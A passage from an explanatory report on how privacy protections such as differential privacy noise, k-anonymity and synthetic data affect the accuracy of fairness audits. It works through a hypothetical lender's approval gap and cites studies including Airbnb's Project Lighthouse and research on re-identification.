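This calculation assumes one application per person. Someone who applied five times could change the counts by five, so the same noise would protect each application at ε but the person only at 5ε. Kifer and colleagues call these action-level and user-level privacy, and regard action-level privacy as a compromise. An auditor should ask whether a stated ε applies to each application or to each person.

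Accuracy also depends on where the lender adds the noise. Adding it directly to the selection-rate gap is inaccurate because there must be enough noise for the worst possible dataset. If a group had only two members, changing one person's group could move the gap by about 50 points. Laplace noise large enough to hide that change would have a standard deviation of 71 points at ε = 1. Hamman and colleagues propose fitting the noise more closely to the real dataset. By their formula, half of the errors in the lender's gap would be under 0.4 points, but one in 20 would exceed 4.8 points because their noise distribution occasionally produces extreme values. Adding Laplace noise to the four counts and computing the gap from those gives a typical error of 0.1 points, even with the noise doubled to hide which group a person belongs to.

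### How the budget runs out

If the lender answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the auditor could average the answers and cut the standard deviation from 14 to 1.4. The lender therefore has to count the privacy loss from every answer. According to Kao and Reiter, two releases at ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy at ε₁ + ε₂. Under their second rule, if no person is in both releases, the total is only the larger of the two. The lender can publish a table for each branch at ε = 0.1 and keep the total at 0.1, provided each applicant appears in only one table.

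Suppose the lender allows a total ε of 0.1 for the audit, and the auditor asks for ten tables that each cover all applicants. Each table gets ε = 0.01. The noise on each count then has a standard deviation of 141, which typically moves group B's approval rate by 5 points.

The auditor would do better to ask for one detailed table and add up its cells. A table by group, decision, product and sex has 16 cells, and each applicant falls into only one of them, so the lender can use the full privacy budget of 0.1 for the whole table. Group B's approvals are the sum of four noisy cells. The noise on that sum has a standard deviation of 28, which moves group B's rate by about 1 point. If the lender divided the budget among four separate tables, the rate would move by 2 points.

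### Which questions survive the noise

The figures below are the typical errors in an approval rate for the lender's simplest table, which has one approved and one rejected count for each group. The two smaller subgroups have the same approval rate as group B, 45%.

| People in the group | Sampling error | Added by noise at ε = 0.1 | Added by noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (group A) | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
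| 2,000 (group B) | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 7 points | about 20 points | 2 points |

Noise matters less in large groups because the same number of extra or missing people is a smaller share of the total. Quadrupling a group's size halves the sampling error but cuts the error from noise to a quarter. Noise is the larger source of error in groups of fewer than about 400 people at ε = 0.1, but only in groups of about four or fewer at ε = 1.

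The lender's main result therefore still holds. At ε = 0.1, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap grows from 2.4 to 2.6 points, and about 15% more applicants would bring it back to 2.4. If the lender had the true outcomes, the auditor could also compare true positive rates. Noise would move group B's rate, based on 1,200 good borrowers, by 0.9 points, compared with a sampling error of 1.4 points. But an auditor could learn almost nothing about a branch with 50 applicants from group B, or about a small ethnic group within one age band. At ε = 1, noise would add little to the sampling error that already limits these comparisons.

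Pooled data from several organisations contains more noise if each adds its own. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) proves a bound on the resulting error in the selection-rate gap. The bound grows with the square root of the number of noise terms and is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. With ten lenders, the noise on each pooled count would have a standard deviation of 45 instead of 14. The pooled groups would usually be larger too, which more than offsets the extra noise if the lenders are of similar size.

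### Widening the interval correctly

An auditor who knows the type and scale of the noise can allow for it. If the group's size n is public and the lender adds noise only to the number approved, Kao and Reiter give the variance of the noisy approval rate as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

The first term is the sampling variance, and the second comes from the noise. For group B at ε = 0.1, the noise widens the 95% margin of error on the approval rate from 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

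This simple interval is less reliable for small groups. In many of Kao and Reiter's simulations with 100 people, it contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. When the true rate was 10% and ε was 0.1, nearly 90% of the intervals extended below 0% or above 100%. Kao and Reiter recommend a Bayesian interval, which weighs every possible true count by how likely it was to produce the noisy one. With 100 people and ε = 0.1, even the better methods gave intervals too wide to be of much use, but the intervals were narrow enough with 1,000 people.

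Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, do the same for a ratio of two rates. They have medical studies in mind, but the disparate impact ratio has the same form. With a for a group's noisy number of approvals and σ² for the variance of the noise (2/ε² for Laplace noise), the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is

(1/a_B − 1/n_B) + (1/a_A − 1/n_A) + σ²(1/a_B² + 1/a_A²)

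The lender's ratio of 0.75 has a 95% interval of 0.712 to 0.790 without noise and 0.706 to 0.797 with noise at ε = 0.1. Both intervals are below 0.8, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule either way.

Shoham and Ligett also tried their method on real medical tables. In a trial of aspirin with about 22,000 people, noise at ε = 0.5 widened the average interval for the ratio from 0.264 to 0.298. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, it widened the average interval from 0.461 to more than 140, because noise sometimes pushes a small count close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. They point out that privacy noise does most damage where there was already too little data for firm conclusions. In an audit, this means that auditors may be unable to assess how a small minority is treated.

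Noise that the lender doesn't disclose is much more dangerous. Suppose an auditor examines a subgroup of 50 people with an approval rate of 45%, not knowing that the lender added noise at ε = 0.1. The auditor would calculate a margin of error of about 14 points, when the true margin is about 42. Even if the lender treats this subgroup the same as a much larger one, the auditor would report a significant difference nearly half the time, instead of one time in 20.

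Privacy doesn't require keeping the method secret either. Kifer and colleagues note that a correctly built system stays secure even when its source code is public, and that publishing the code lets users adjust their analyses. Outsiders can also check the code for mistakes, which matters because testing a system's output alone can't prove that it satisfies differential privacy.

Adjusting noisy counts before publishing them can cause bias. At ε = 0.1, a true count of 3 will often come out negative, and if an organisation publishes zero whenever that happens, the published figure will average 6.7. If the lender had 300 branches, with applicants from both groups spread evenly among them, and an auditor added up the branch tables, group B's approval rate would be about 48% and group A's 58%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 9, and the lender would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio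 of 0.84. If the lender left the negative counts in, the totals would be right on average, though imprecise because they would include the noise from all 300 branches. Kifer and colleagues recommend releasing the raw noisy counts, as Facebook did in its link-sharing dataset, and leaving any adjustments to the user.

Rounded and suppressed figures are even harder to allow for. In 2021 LinkedIn gave advertisers only rough audience sizes, and none for audiences under 300. It also withheld the number of ad impressions in any county with fewer than three. LinkedIn didn't report gender, so auditors who ran job ads there that February inferred it from location, drawing the men in their audience from half of North Carolina's counties and the women from the other half. Between 31% and 44% of impressions had no county, so the auditors couldn't assign a gender to them. They judged that this probably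 didn't distort their conclusions, but they had to assume that the missing impressions resembled the rest. The suppression also gave only limited privacy, because the auditors got around the 300-person minimum by combining targeting criteria and subtracting one estimate from another.

### A design for platform audits

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed an audit that uses the Laplace mechanism to test how social media platforms choose whom to show content. The platform's algorithm gives each user a relevance score, which predicts how likely that person is to engage with a given post or ad. The audit has four steps:

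1. The auditor chooses some content, such as an ad for an engineering job, and uploads a list of users whose sex or race the auditor knows.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each of these users.
3. The platform counts how many users in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the scores of qualified people in the different groups.

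The auditor can recruit volunteers for the list, so the platform doesn't need to collect anyone's race. The noise protects information about a user's past activity that the scores might reveal, and the platform keeps its code and training data private. If the auditor tests several ads on the same people, the tests have to share one privacy budget.

Imana and colleagues calculated how many more people an audit needs when noise is added. In their example there are two groups and 100 possible scores, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that no score is more than 20 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. This takes 450 qualified people from each group without the noise and 1,879 with it, or 4.17 times as many. They prove that the factor cannot exceed 6.34 if ε is greater than half the tolerated gap, which is 0.1 in this example.

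These figures come from a theorem, not from a trial on a platform. Most of the increase arises because the proof reserves half of the tolerated error for the noise, and halving the room for sampling error quadruples the required sample. The factor is also the same for every permitted ε, although the noise at ε = 1 is a tenth of the noise at ε = 0.1. The factor is best read as a safe upper estimate. The lender's case, where 15% more applicants would offset the noise, is probably closer to what an auditor of large groups would see.

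The design depends on the platform running the same algorithm that it uses on real users and reporting the scores truthfully, apart from the noise. Imana and colleagues expect legal penalties and reputational risk to motivate platforms to do this. They leave technical checks to future work and the trial itself to a future collaboration with a platform. Burnat and Davidson (2026) found in *The Accountability Paradox* that the major platforms had cut back researchers' access, but they still list differentially private interfaces among their proposals.

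### Noise in each person's answer

The lender in these examples holds the true records and adds noise only to the totals, whereas randomised response adds noise to each person's record. In the version described by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and let the second coin decide the answer. Nobody else can be sure whether any one answer is true, but an auditor who knows the odds can estimate the true proportions.

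*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses this method to measure whether its algorithms treat ethnic groups alike. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, using six categories. LinkedIn randomises each of these records before analysis. With k categories, a record keeps its true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and switches to each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). With six categories and ε = 1, a record would keep its true category only 35% of the time.

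With two groups, a label stays correct with probability q = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. If the lender randomised its applicants' labels this way, about 3,610 people would appear to belong to group B, but nearly 60% of them would be from group A, because group A is much larger. An auditor who didn't know about the randomisation would calculate a gap in approval rates of 4.8 points instead of 15, and the lender would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.92.

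An auditor who knows q can undo this bias for each decision separately:

true number in group B = (number labelled B − (1 − q) × number in both groups) / (2q − 1)

The lender approved 5,700 people, and about 1,949 of them would carry the label B. The formula gives (1,949 − 0.269 × 5,700)/0.462, or about 900, which is the true number. The same calculation for the rejected applicants gives 1,100. With more than two categories, the auditor takes the observed share and subtracts the probability of a switch to one particular wrong category, then divides the result by the probability of keeping the true category minus the switching probability.

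The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error, because the denominator 2q − 1 is small. For the lender's 15-point gap, the 95% margins would be:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on the four counts | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Randomised group labels | 6.4 points | about 62 points |

Adding noise to a total takes one random draw, while randomising the labels adds uncertainty about each of the 10,000 applicants. At ε = 0.1 the randomised labels are almost pure chance, so an audit that uses them is worthless.

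Randomised response makes sense when people don't want to trust whoever calculates the totals. Osoba and colleagues consider it the stronger protection because it applies before anyone combines or analyses the records, and they contrast it with Meta's Variance Reduction System, which adds noise to the totals. That advantage is small for a lender that already holds the true records, and the lender could give the auditor a far more accurate result by adding noise to the totals instead.

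Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest another use, in which the organisation randomises every column of its records and gives the auditor the randomised records. The auditor could then regroup people in any way, which isn't possible with totals. But the privacy losses from the columns add up, so a record with ten columns, each randomised at ε = 1, has a total ε of 10.

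## Individual records with details removed or blurred

Randomising every column makes the audit much less accurate. A more common approach keeps most of the true values and removes or blurs the details that could identify a person. The auditor still gets one row per applicant.

Here are eight invented applications from the lender's file:

| Name | Postcode | Age | Occupation | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
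| Adams | 4011 | 32 | Teacher | A | Approved |
| Brook | 4013 | 35 | Driver | A | Approved |
| Clark | 4018 | 38 | Nurse | B | Approved |
| Dunn | 4022 | 54 | Builder | A | Rejected |
| Ellis | 4025 | 58 | Cook | A | Rejected |
| Ford | 4027 | 61 | Dentist | B | Rejected |
| Grant | 7750 | 23 | Student | B | Rejected |
| Hayes | 9304 | 79 | Retired | B | Rejected |

The lender approved two of the four applicants from group A and one of the four from group B, a gap of 25 points.

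### What each change does to the records

Removing the names leaves the gap as it was, but the neighbour can still find the dentist's row.

The lender can also drop columns, such as occupation. Sharing only what the auditor needs is called data minimisation, and EU law requires it. If the lender dropped every column except group and decision, nobody could pick out a row, because every row in the full file would be identical to at least 899 others. But the auditor would then learn nothing beyond the four totals.

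Coarsening, or generalisation, replaces an exact value with a wider one, such as an age with an age band. Suppression deletes records that are still unusual afterwards. Together they can produce k-anonymity, in which every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. For k = 3, with postcode and age as the quasi-identifiers, the lender could coarsen both columns and suppress Grant and Hayes, who resemble nobody else:

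| Postcode | Age | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010–4019 | 30–39 | A | Approved |
| 4010–4019 | 30–39 | A | Approved |
| 4010–4019 | 30–39 | B | Approved |
| 4020–4029 | 50–69 | A | Rejected |
| 4020–4029 | 50–69 | A | Rejected |
| 4020–4029 | 50–69 | B | Rejected |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 50%. The gap vanished because both suppressed records were rejections from group B. Coarsening played no part, because it didn't change the group and decision columns.

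All three rows that fit the dentist are rejections, so k-anonymity hasn't prevented attribute disclosure. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least l different values of the confidential attribute. The lender could reach l = 2 by merging the two sets into one, with postcodes 4010–4029 and ages 30–69, but the auditor could then no longer compare applicants by age or district.

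Even l-diversity allows a set with 19 rejections and one approval, which would make the neighbour 95% sure of a rejection. T-closeness requires the confidential values in each set to be distributed almost as they are in the whole file. For a yes-or-no decision, each set's approval rate must be within t of the overall rate. The merged table meets this standard for any t, because its only set is the whole file.

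The neighbour probably also knows the dentist's group, and only one of the three matching rows is from group B. The lender therefore has good reason to treat group as a quasi-identifier too, but doing so can ruin the audit. Even the merged table has only two records from group B, so k = 3 would require the lender to suppress both or combine "A" and "B" into one category.

| Version of the eight records | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
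|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| Names removed, occupation dropped | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| Postcode and age coarsened | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| Rare records suppressed (k = 3) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Sets merged (l = 2, any t) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Group treated as a quasi-identifier (k = 3) | 2 of 4 | none left | unknown |

If group is a quasi-identifier, t-closeness also limits the gap between the groups' approval rates in the released records. In the full file, the overall approval rate is 57%, and group B's is 12 points lower. If t is 0.05, group B's rate can be at most 5 points below the overall rate. Given the groups' current sizes, the gap between them can then be at most 6.25 points, so the released file can't show the lender's true gap of 15 points.

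There is no agreed value for k. Basu and colleagues surveyed the values that health agencies and other institutions use and found a range from 3 to 30, with 5 the most common. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that a principled choice is difficult because nobody has a straightforward way to work out how much a larger k reduces the risk of a privacy incident.

### Gaps that bands hide or create

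Coarse age bands can mislead an auditor who compares applicants by age, though they don't affect the lender's 15-point gap, which is calculated without ages. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants under 60 and 40% of those aged 60 or over. If it supplies ages as 45–54, 55–64 and 65–74, and half the applicants in the middle band are under 60, the auditor will see approval rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. That looks like a gradual decline, but the rate drops by 20 points at age 60. The auditor can prevent this by telling the lender in advance where the bands should start and end. Wide postcode areas can similarly hide a neighbourhood where the lender rejects almost everyone.

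Bands can also cause a false alarm when the auditor uses them to compare similar applicants. Suppose the lender approves 40% of people who earn 20,000 to 30,000 and 70% of those who earn 30,000 to 40,000, regardless of group. The auditor sees only one band, from 20,000 to 40,000. If two thirds of group A's applicants in that band earn more than 30,000, but only one third of group B's do, the approval rate will be 60% for group A and 50% for group B. The auditor would find a 10-point gap between people with apparently similar incomes, although the lender treats the groups alike.

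### Suppression removes small minorities first

Suppose the lender sorts its 10,000 applicants into 25 districts, 10 age bands and two sexes, for 500 combinations. It also treats group as a quasi-identifier and suppresses every record that matches fewer than four others (k = 5). If applicants are spread across the combinations at random, the losses depend heavily on group size. The last row shows what would happen to a third, smaller group.

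| People in the group | Average per combination | Records suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (group A) | 16 | about 0.01% |
| 2,000 (group B) | 4 | 43% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 99.9% |

If the missing 43% of group B were typical of the group, leaving them out would only widen the margin of error on the gap from 2.4 points to 3.1. But people with few matches may differ from the rest. Suppose the lender approves 55% of the half of group B who live near many others from their group, and 35% of the more isolated half. If it suppresses the isolated half's records, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the lender passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.92.

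If the lender also treats the decision as a quasi-identifier, suppression causes bias even when applicants are spread at random. Records with the less common decision in each group are more likely to lack matches, so the lender suppresses a larger share of them. In group A, where rejection is less common, the approval rate rises from 60% to 63%. In group B, where approval is less common, the rate falls from 45% to 33%. The gap doubles from 15 to 30 points, and only about 300 of group B's 2,000 records are left.

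Angiuli and Waldo (2016) also warn in *Statistical Tradeoffs between Generalization and Suppression* that altering records to reach k-anonymity can significantly distort a dataset's statistics. As with other exclusions, an auditor who knows how many records were suppressed for each combination of group and decision can add them back to the totals.

### When the auditor has to run the model

If the lender supplies its loan decisions, dropping the income column doesn't affect the selection-rate gap, because it doesn't change who got a loan. If the lender instead supplies the trimmed records and access to the algorithm, the auditor has to fill in an income for each applicant, because the algorithm requires income as an input.

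Suppose the algorithm approves everyone who earns more than 30,000, which includes 60% of group A and 45% of group B. If the income column is missing and the auditor enters the average of 34,000 for everyone, the algorithm will approve all 10,000 applicants and the audit will find no gap between the groups. Most real algorithms use many columns, so losing one may matter less, and Zaccour and colleagues have measured the effect. If the missing column is the group itself, the auditor has to guess each applicant's group.

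The lender can avoid the problem by running the algorithm on the complete records and adding the results to the trimmed records, but the auditor then has to trust that the results are genuine.

### Airbnb's system

Airbnb's anti-discrimination team combined several of these methods in its measurement of acceptance rates by perceived race. Basu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The team counts each guest's accepted and rejected booking requests and makes the counts k-anonymous. In their example with five guests and k = 2, two guests have one acceptance each, but one has a single rejection and the other has two. The team gives both the average of 1.5 rejections. Two other guests already match. The fifth has 11 acceptances, and the team suppresses that record.
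2. The team's software gives each row a random number and discards the link to the guest's account. It puts the row numbers, first names and photo links in a separate file, encrypted so that only an outside partner can open it.
3. The partner's staff look at each name and photo and record the race they perceive. The partner may not use software for this. It sends back only the row numbers and labels, encrypted so that only the team can open them.
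4. The software joins the labels to the counts. If all the guests in a matching set have the same perceived race, it changes one label at random. The data then has p-sensitivity with p = 2, meaning at least two different labels in every set, which is the same as the simplest form of l-diversity.
5. The software removes the row numbers, and the team measures the gap. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days.

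Airbnb creates an encrypted file that connects row numbers to photos but can't open it afterwards, so it can't use the file to trace a label back to a guest. The team still considered it likely that a malicious employee of the partner could match profile photos to public ones. It thought a team member was less likely to alter the software to keep the discarded link, but doing so would expose every guest in the data.

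To measure how this protection affects Airbnb's ability to detect changes in the acceptance gap, the team simulated experiments in which Airbnb changes something for half of its hosts and checks whether the gap narrows. They ran each set-up about 1,000 times, with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests. With k at 5 or 10, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest change that an experiment would detect at least 80% of the time) was 0 to 20% larger than without anonymisation. Airbnb can compensate by running experiments for longer, though offsetting a 20% increase would take about 44% more booking requests.

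But more data doesn't remove bias. With 400,000 requests and a true narrowing of 1 point, the average estimate was 3.4% too small at k = 5 and 11.3% too small at k = 100. The team leaves the cause to future work. One plausible cause is the averaging, which gives black and white guests in the same set the same record. The random relabelling probably matters less, because in most simulations with k of at least 5, fewer than 1% of rows were in sets with only one race. The team also notes that active guests' records are more likely to be altered. In the five-guest example, suppressing the busiest guest lowers the overall acceptance rate from 74% to 55%.

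The team chose k = 5 and p = 2. These values suit a national figure based on a few simple counts, but the team expects comparisons between regions to be harder because fewer guests would match.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports results from the programme that uses this system. In 2021, guests perceived as black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts and guests perceived as white in 94.1%. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. But black guests' attempts still failed 1.37 times as often as white guests' in 2023, compared with 1.46 times as often in 2021. These rates include instant bookings, which hosts don't have to approve. Airbnb made instant booking available to more guests over this period, so the gap may have narrowed without any change in how hosts respond to requests.

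This is an internal measurement, not a third-party audit. Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) calls the programme an in-house initiative. The labelling partner works for Airbnb under a confidentiality agreement. Outside experts, including the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney and two members of ORCAA, commented on the paper describing the method, but their comments don't enable outsiders to check the published rates.

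### Training a model on anonymised records

An organisation might also use anonymised records to build an algorithm. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects fairness. They applied k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness to three public datasets, two about income and one about criminal defendants. They then compared models trained on the anonymised records with models trained on the original records.

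Gaps between groups generally grew under both k-anonymity and t-closeness. In one income dataset, with k = 100, the gap between men and women in true positive rates rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the selection-rate gap rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. (The paper's abstract gives the deterioration as up to "four orders of magnitude", but the increase from 0.2 to 0.8 is fourfold.) Allowing more suppression had mixed effects on these gaps. The models also tended to treat similar people more consistently, but Arcolezi and colleagues caution that this is mainly because blurring makes people look alike.

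These were severe conditions. The researchers treated every column except the outcome as a quasi-identifier and let the software suppress up to 20% of records. They also blurred the records they used to test the models.

The experiment suggests that an auditor who can't use the lender's algorithm, and trains an imitation on blurred records, could find a much larger gap than the original algorithm produces. The results are less relevant to an audit of the lender's actual decisions. The algorithm made those decisions from complete records, and blurring a copy of the records doesn't change the decisions, so an audit with anonymised data wouldn't necessarily exaggerate the gap by the same amount.

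### How often people can be identified

A few details can single someone out. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) found that date of birth, area, marital status and gender made 78.7% of people unique in a US dataset of 3 million. They estimate from a statistical model of Massachusetts that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans.

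Sharing a random sample of the lender's records would give the applicants little protection. Some statisticians object that most datasets are incomplete, so a record that seems to match a person may belong to someone else. But Rocher and colleagues' model can estimate the chance that a match is right. Trained on only 1% of the population, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average when it rated a person as more than 95% likely to be unique.

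Being unique isn't the same as being identified, since an attacker also needs another source that connects the details to a name. Researchers have tried this with real data:

| Data | Who the researchers looked for | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospital records without names | People in 81 news stories about hospital stays | 35 (43%) |
| Environmental health study that met a US medical privacy standard | 32 participants | 8 (25%) |
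| Online course records from edX, made 5-anonymous | 135 students with distinctive records | 3 (2%) |

The hospital figures come from *Saying it's Anonymous Doesn't Make It So*, by Sweeney, von Loewenfeldt and Perry. A reporter who contacted patients found the matches correct. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues carried out the health study test in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, and Sweeney (2018) gives the counts. For the edX test, in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) searched LinkedIn for matching profiles and estimates a 90–95% chance that each match is correct.

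None of these percentages measures the risk for a typical record. News stories tend to cover unusual events, and Cohen chose students who were easy to tell apart but could see only some LinkedIn profiles. The hospital test is most like the case of the lender's neighbour, who already knows something about the dentist and wants to learn the rest.

The edX release also shows how k-anonymity can fail even when experts apply it. Its creators removed 20% of the students. They checked each course's details separately, and the list of courses each student took, but not all of these together, and 7.1% of the published students were unique on the combined details. Cohen also proves that blurring every column may not be enough, because software that blurs as little as possible can reveal what it hid. If two otherwise matching records both have their sex blurred, one must belong to a man and the other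 to a woman, because otherwise the blurring would have been unnecessary. The proof uses specially constructed data, and Cohen hasn't yet tested the attack on real anonymisation software.

Removing columns reduces the risk of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, an algorithm matched 94.9% of adults to their records using activity and demographic data. When age and sex were the only demographic details, it matched 32.0%.

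In 2008 Richard Sander, a law professor who studied affirmative action, asked the State Bar of California for individual exam records with each person's race, law school and grades. The Bar refused, and Sander sued. His experts proposed four ways to protect the data, two of which they described as k-anonymous. Sweeney, an expert witness in the case, found that none of the four gave the promised protection, and that all of them left black and Hispanic test-takers significantly easier to identify than white ones. The trial court refused to order the release, and an appeal court upheld the decision. Sweeney's paper about the case isn't neutral, since her co-authors were lawyers for the Bar. But small groups would face the same problem in any audit file, because their members match fewer other records and so are either easier to identify or the first to have their records suppressed.

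After Sweeney's hospital test, Washington State strengthened the protection of the public records and made a more detailed version available to people who apply for it.

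## Synthetic records in place of real ones

Each row in the lender's file belongs to a real applicant, no matter how much the lender blurs the data. Synthetic data is meant to remove that link. The lender fits a statistical model to its 10,000 records, generates 10,000 artificial applicants from the model, and gives the auditor those instead. The synthetic file has the same columns as the original, so the auditor can regroup applicants freely, which totals don't allow. But the auditor will find only the disparities that the model contains.

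### How software makes the records

A Gaussian copula models each column separately and then links the columns through correlations. The software ranks the values in each column and converts the ranks into positions on a bell curve. It calculates the correlation between each pair of converted columns and draws artificial rows with the same correlations. It then converts each number back into an income, an age or a decision. Every column keeps its original distribution, but the method describes the relationship between any two columns with a single number.

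A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator receives a mix of real and artificial records and estimates which are real. After each round, the software adjusts the generator to make its records harder to distinguish from real ones, and adjusts the discriminator to distinguish them better. CTGAN is a widely used GAN for tabular data. Nobody specifies which relationships between columns the generator must reproduce.

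PrivBayes uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which few other columns each column directly depends on. The software chooses these links by how well the columns predict each other, with some randomness for privacy. It then counts how often each value occurs alongside the values it depends on, and adds noise to the counts. It generates each artificial applicant one column at a time, for example a product, then an income given the product, then a decision given both. The smaller the privacy budget ε, the fewer links each column can have.

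Other methods start from marginals, which are tables of counts for one, two or three columns at a time. *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?* (Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps: choose the tables, add noise to their counts, and generate records that fit the noisy counts. One such method, MST, links the columns in a tree, so it would use nine of the 45 possible pairs in a ten-column file. Another, AIM, lets the data holder list the tables that matter most. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) describes AIM as the state of the art for differentially private tabular data, and reports that methods built on marginals often produce more useful data than neural networks do.

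### How a disparity disappears

Suppose the lender's generator reproduces the share of applicants in group B (20%) and the share of approvals (57%), but not the link between group and decision. The synthetic data will then have an approval rate of about 57% in both groups. The disparate impact ratio is 1.0, so the auditor misses the disparity. If the generator captures a third of the link, the approval rates are 53% for group B and 58% for the other group, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.91.

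Synthetic records can easily lose the link between group and decision because it is statistically weak. In the lender's file, the correlation is only 0.12, and erasing the gap between groups entirely would change just 480 of the 10,000 decisions. Income and debts probably predict the decision far better, so software that keeps only the strongest links will keep those instead.

Synthetic records can preserve a gap between groups even if the generator doesn't link group directly to decision. In the earlier split by product, the whole 15-point gap arose because group B applied for more mortgages, so a generator that links group to product and product to decision would reproduce it. But if the lender also rejected more of group B within each product, the synthetic records would lose that part of the gap, which is the part that most needs explaining.

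A generator can reproduce the relationship between every pair of columns and still lose a gap that involves three. In the earlier example, the lender approved 75% of men in group B but only 45% of women. The tables for pairs of columns show only that the approval rate was 60% in each group, and 63% for men and 57% for women across both groups. Synthetic records from a generator fitted to those tables would show approval rates of 63% for men in group B and 57% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

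*The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) reports a similar loss in simulated medical data. The researchers created patients whose chance of dying depended on their therapy and age, then trained CTGAN on samples of up to 5,000 of them. In the synthetic patients, the average effect of therapy on death was practically zero. The researchers suspect that the common quality score they used to tune CTGAN contributed. That score compares one column at a time, so a synthetic file from the lender with no gap could score perfectly.

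Some generators reduce disparities on purpose. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) presents one designed to help developers train fairer models. It draws equal numbers of records from each group and guides the values in the other columns according to group. Models trained on its records had an average disparate impact ratio of 0.70 across three datasets, 47% higher than with an earlier generator of this kind. Such records may be useful for training, but an auditor who used them would be measuring disparities that the generator had already reduced.

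### Why small groups come out worst

The smoothed histogram, one of five methods that Montoya Perez and colleagues tested, moves a small group's approval rate a larger share of the way to 50% than a large group's. To produce m synthetic records, it adds 2m/ε to every cell of the original table and draws records in proportion to the results. If the lender wants 1,000 records at ε = 1, it adds 2,000 to each of its four counts. Group A's approval rate falls from 60% to 57%, a third of the way to 50%. Group B's rises from 45% to 48%, two thirds of the way, and the rate for a group of 200 people would move 95% of the way. The gap between A and B shrinks from 15 points to 8, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.85.

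Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how accurately other generators describe different groups. They took about 490,000 records from a US census survey, with roughly ten white people for every black person, and split them at random ten times. For each split, they produced 500,000 synthetic records with each method. For each group, they compared every two-column table from the synthetic records with the same table from the real ones. The error below is the percentage of records that would have to move to another cell for the tables to match, averaged over all the tables.

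| Method | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| AIM without privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

For comparison, moving both of the lender's groups to 57% would be an error of 3 for group A and 12 for group B.

Privacy noise can't be the main cause, since AIM did no better without it. Andrey and colleagues looked for other causes in artificial data with six yes-or-no columns. When one group made up only 10% of the records, every method they compared without strong privacy noise described that group less accurately. The error tended to grow when the small group also had more complicated relationships between columns. The researchers think some software chooses relationships that suit the majority and applies them to everyone.

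Fitting a separate model to each group often helps. With AIM at ε = 10, it cut the error for black men from 8.2 to 4.4. At ε = 1, the error fell only from 8.6 to 8.1, because each model is fitted to noisy data from just one group. The study didn't measure selection-rate gaps, and such errors could widen a gap as well as narrow it.

### False alarms and misplaced confidence

Montoya Perez and colleagues tested how often synthetic data shows a difference that doesn't exist. They drew two groups from the same population, made synthetic versions, and applied a standard test for a difference between groups. They repeated each set-up 1,000 times. A valid test should wrongly find a difference in at most 5% of cases.

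In one example with 500 people and ε = 0.1, the test found no sign of a difference in the real data (p = 0.90) but very strong evidence of one in the synthetic data (p = 0.00002). The original table had 200 cells with an average of 2.5 people each, and the noise added to each cell had a standard deviation of 28. The generator turned that noise into artificial people, who were then tested as if they were real.

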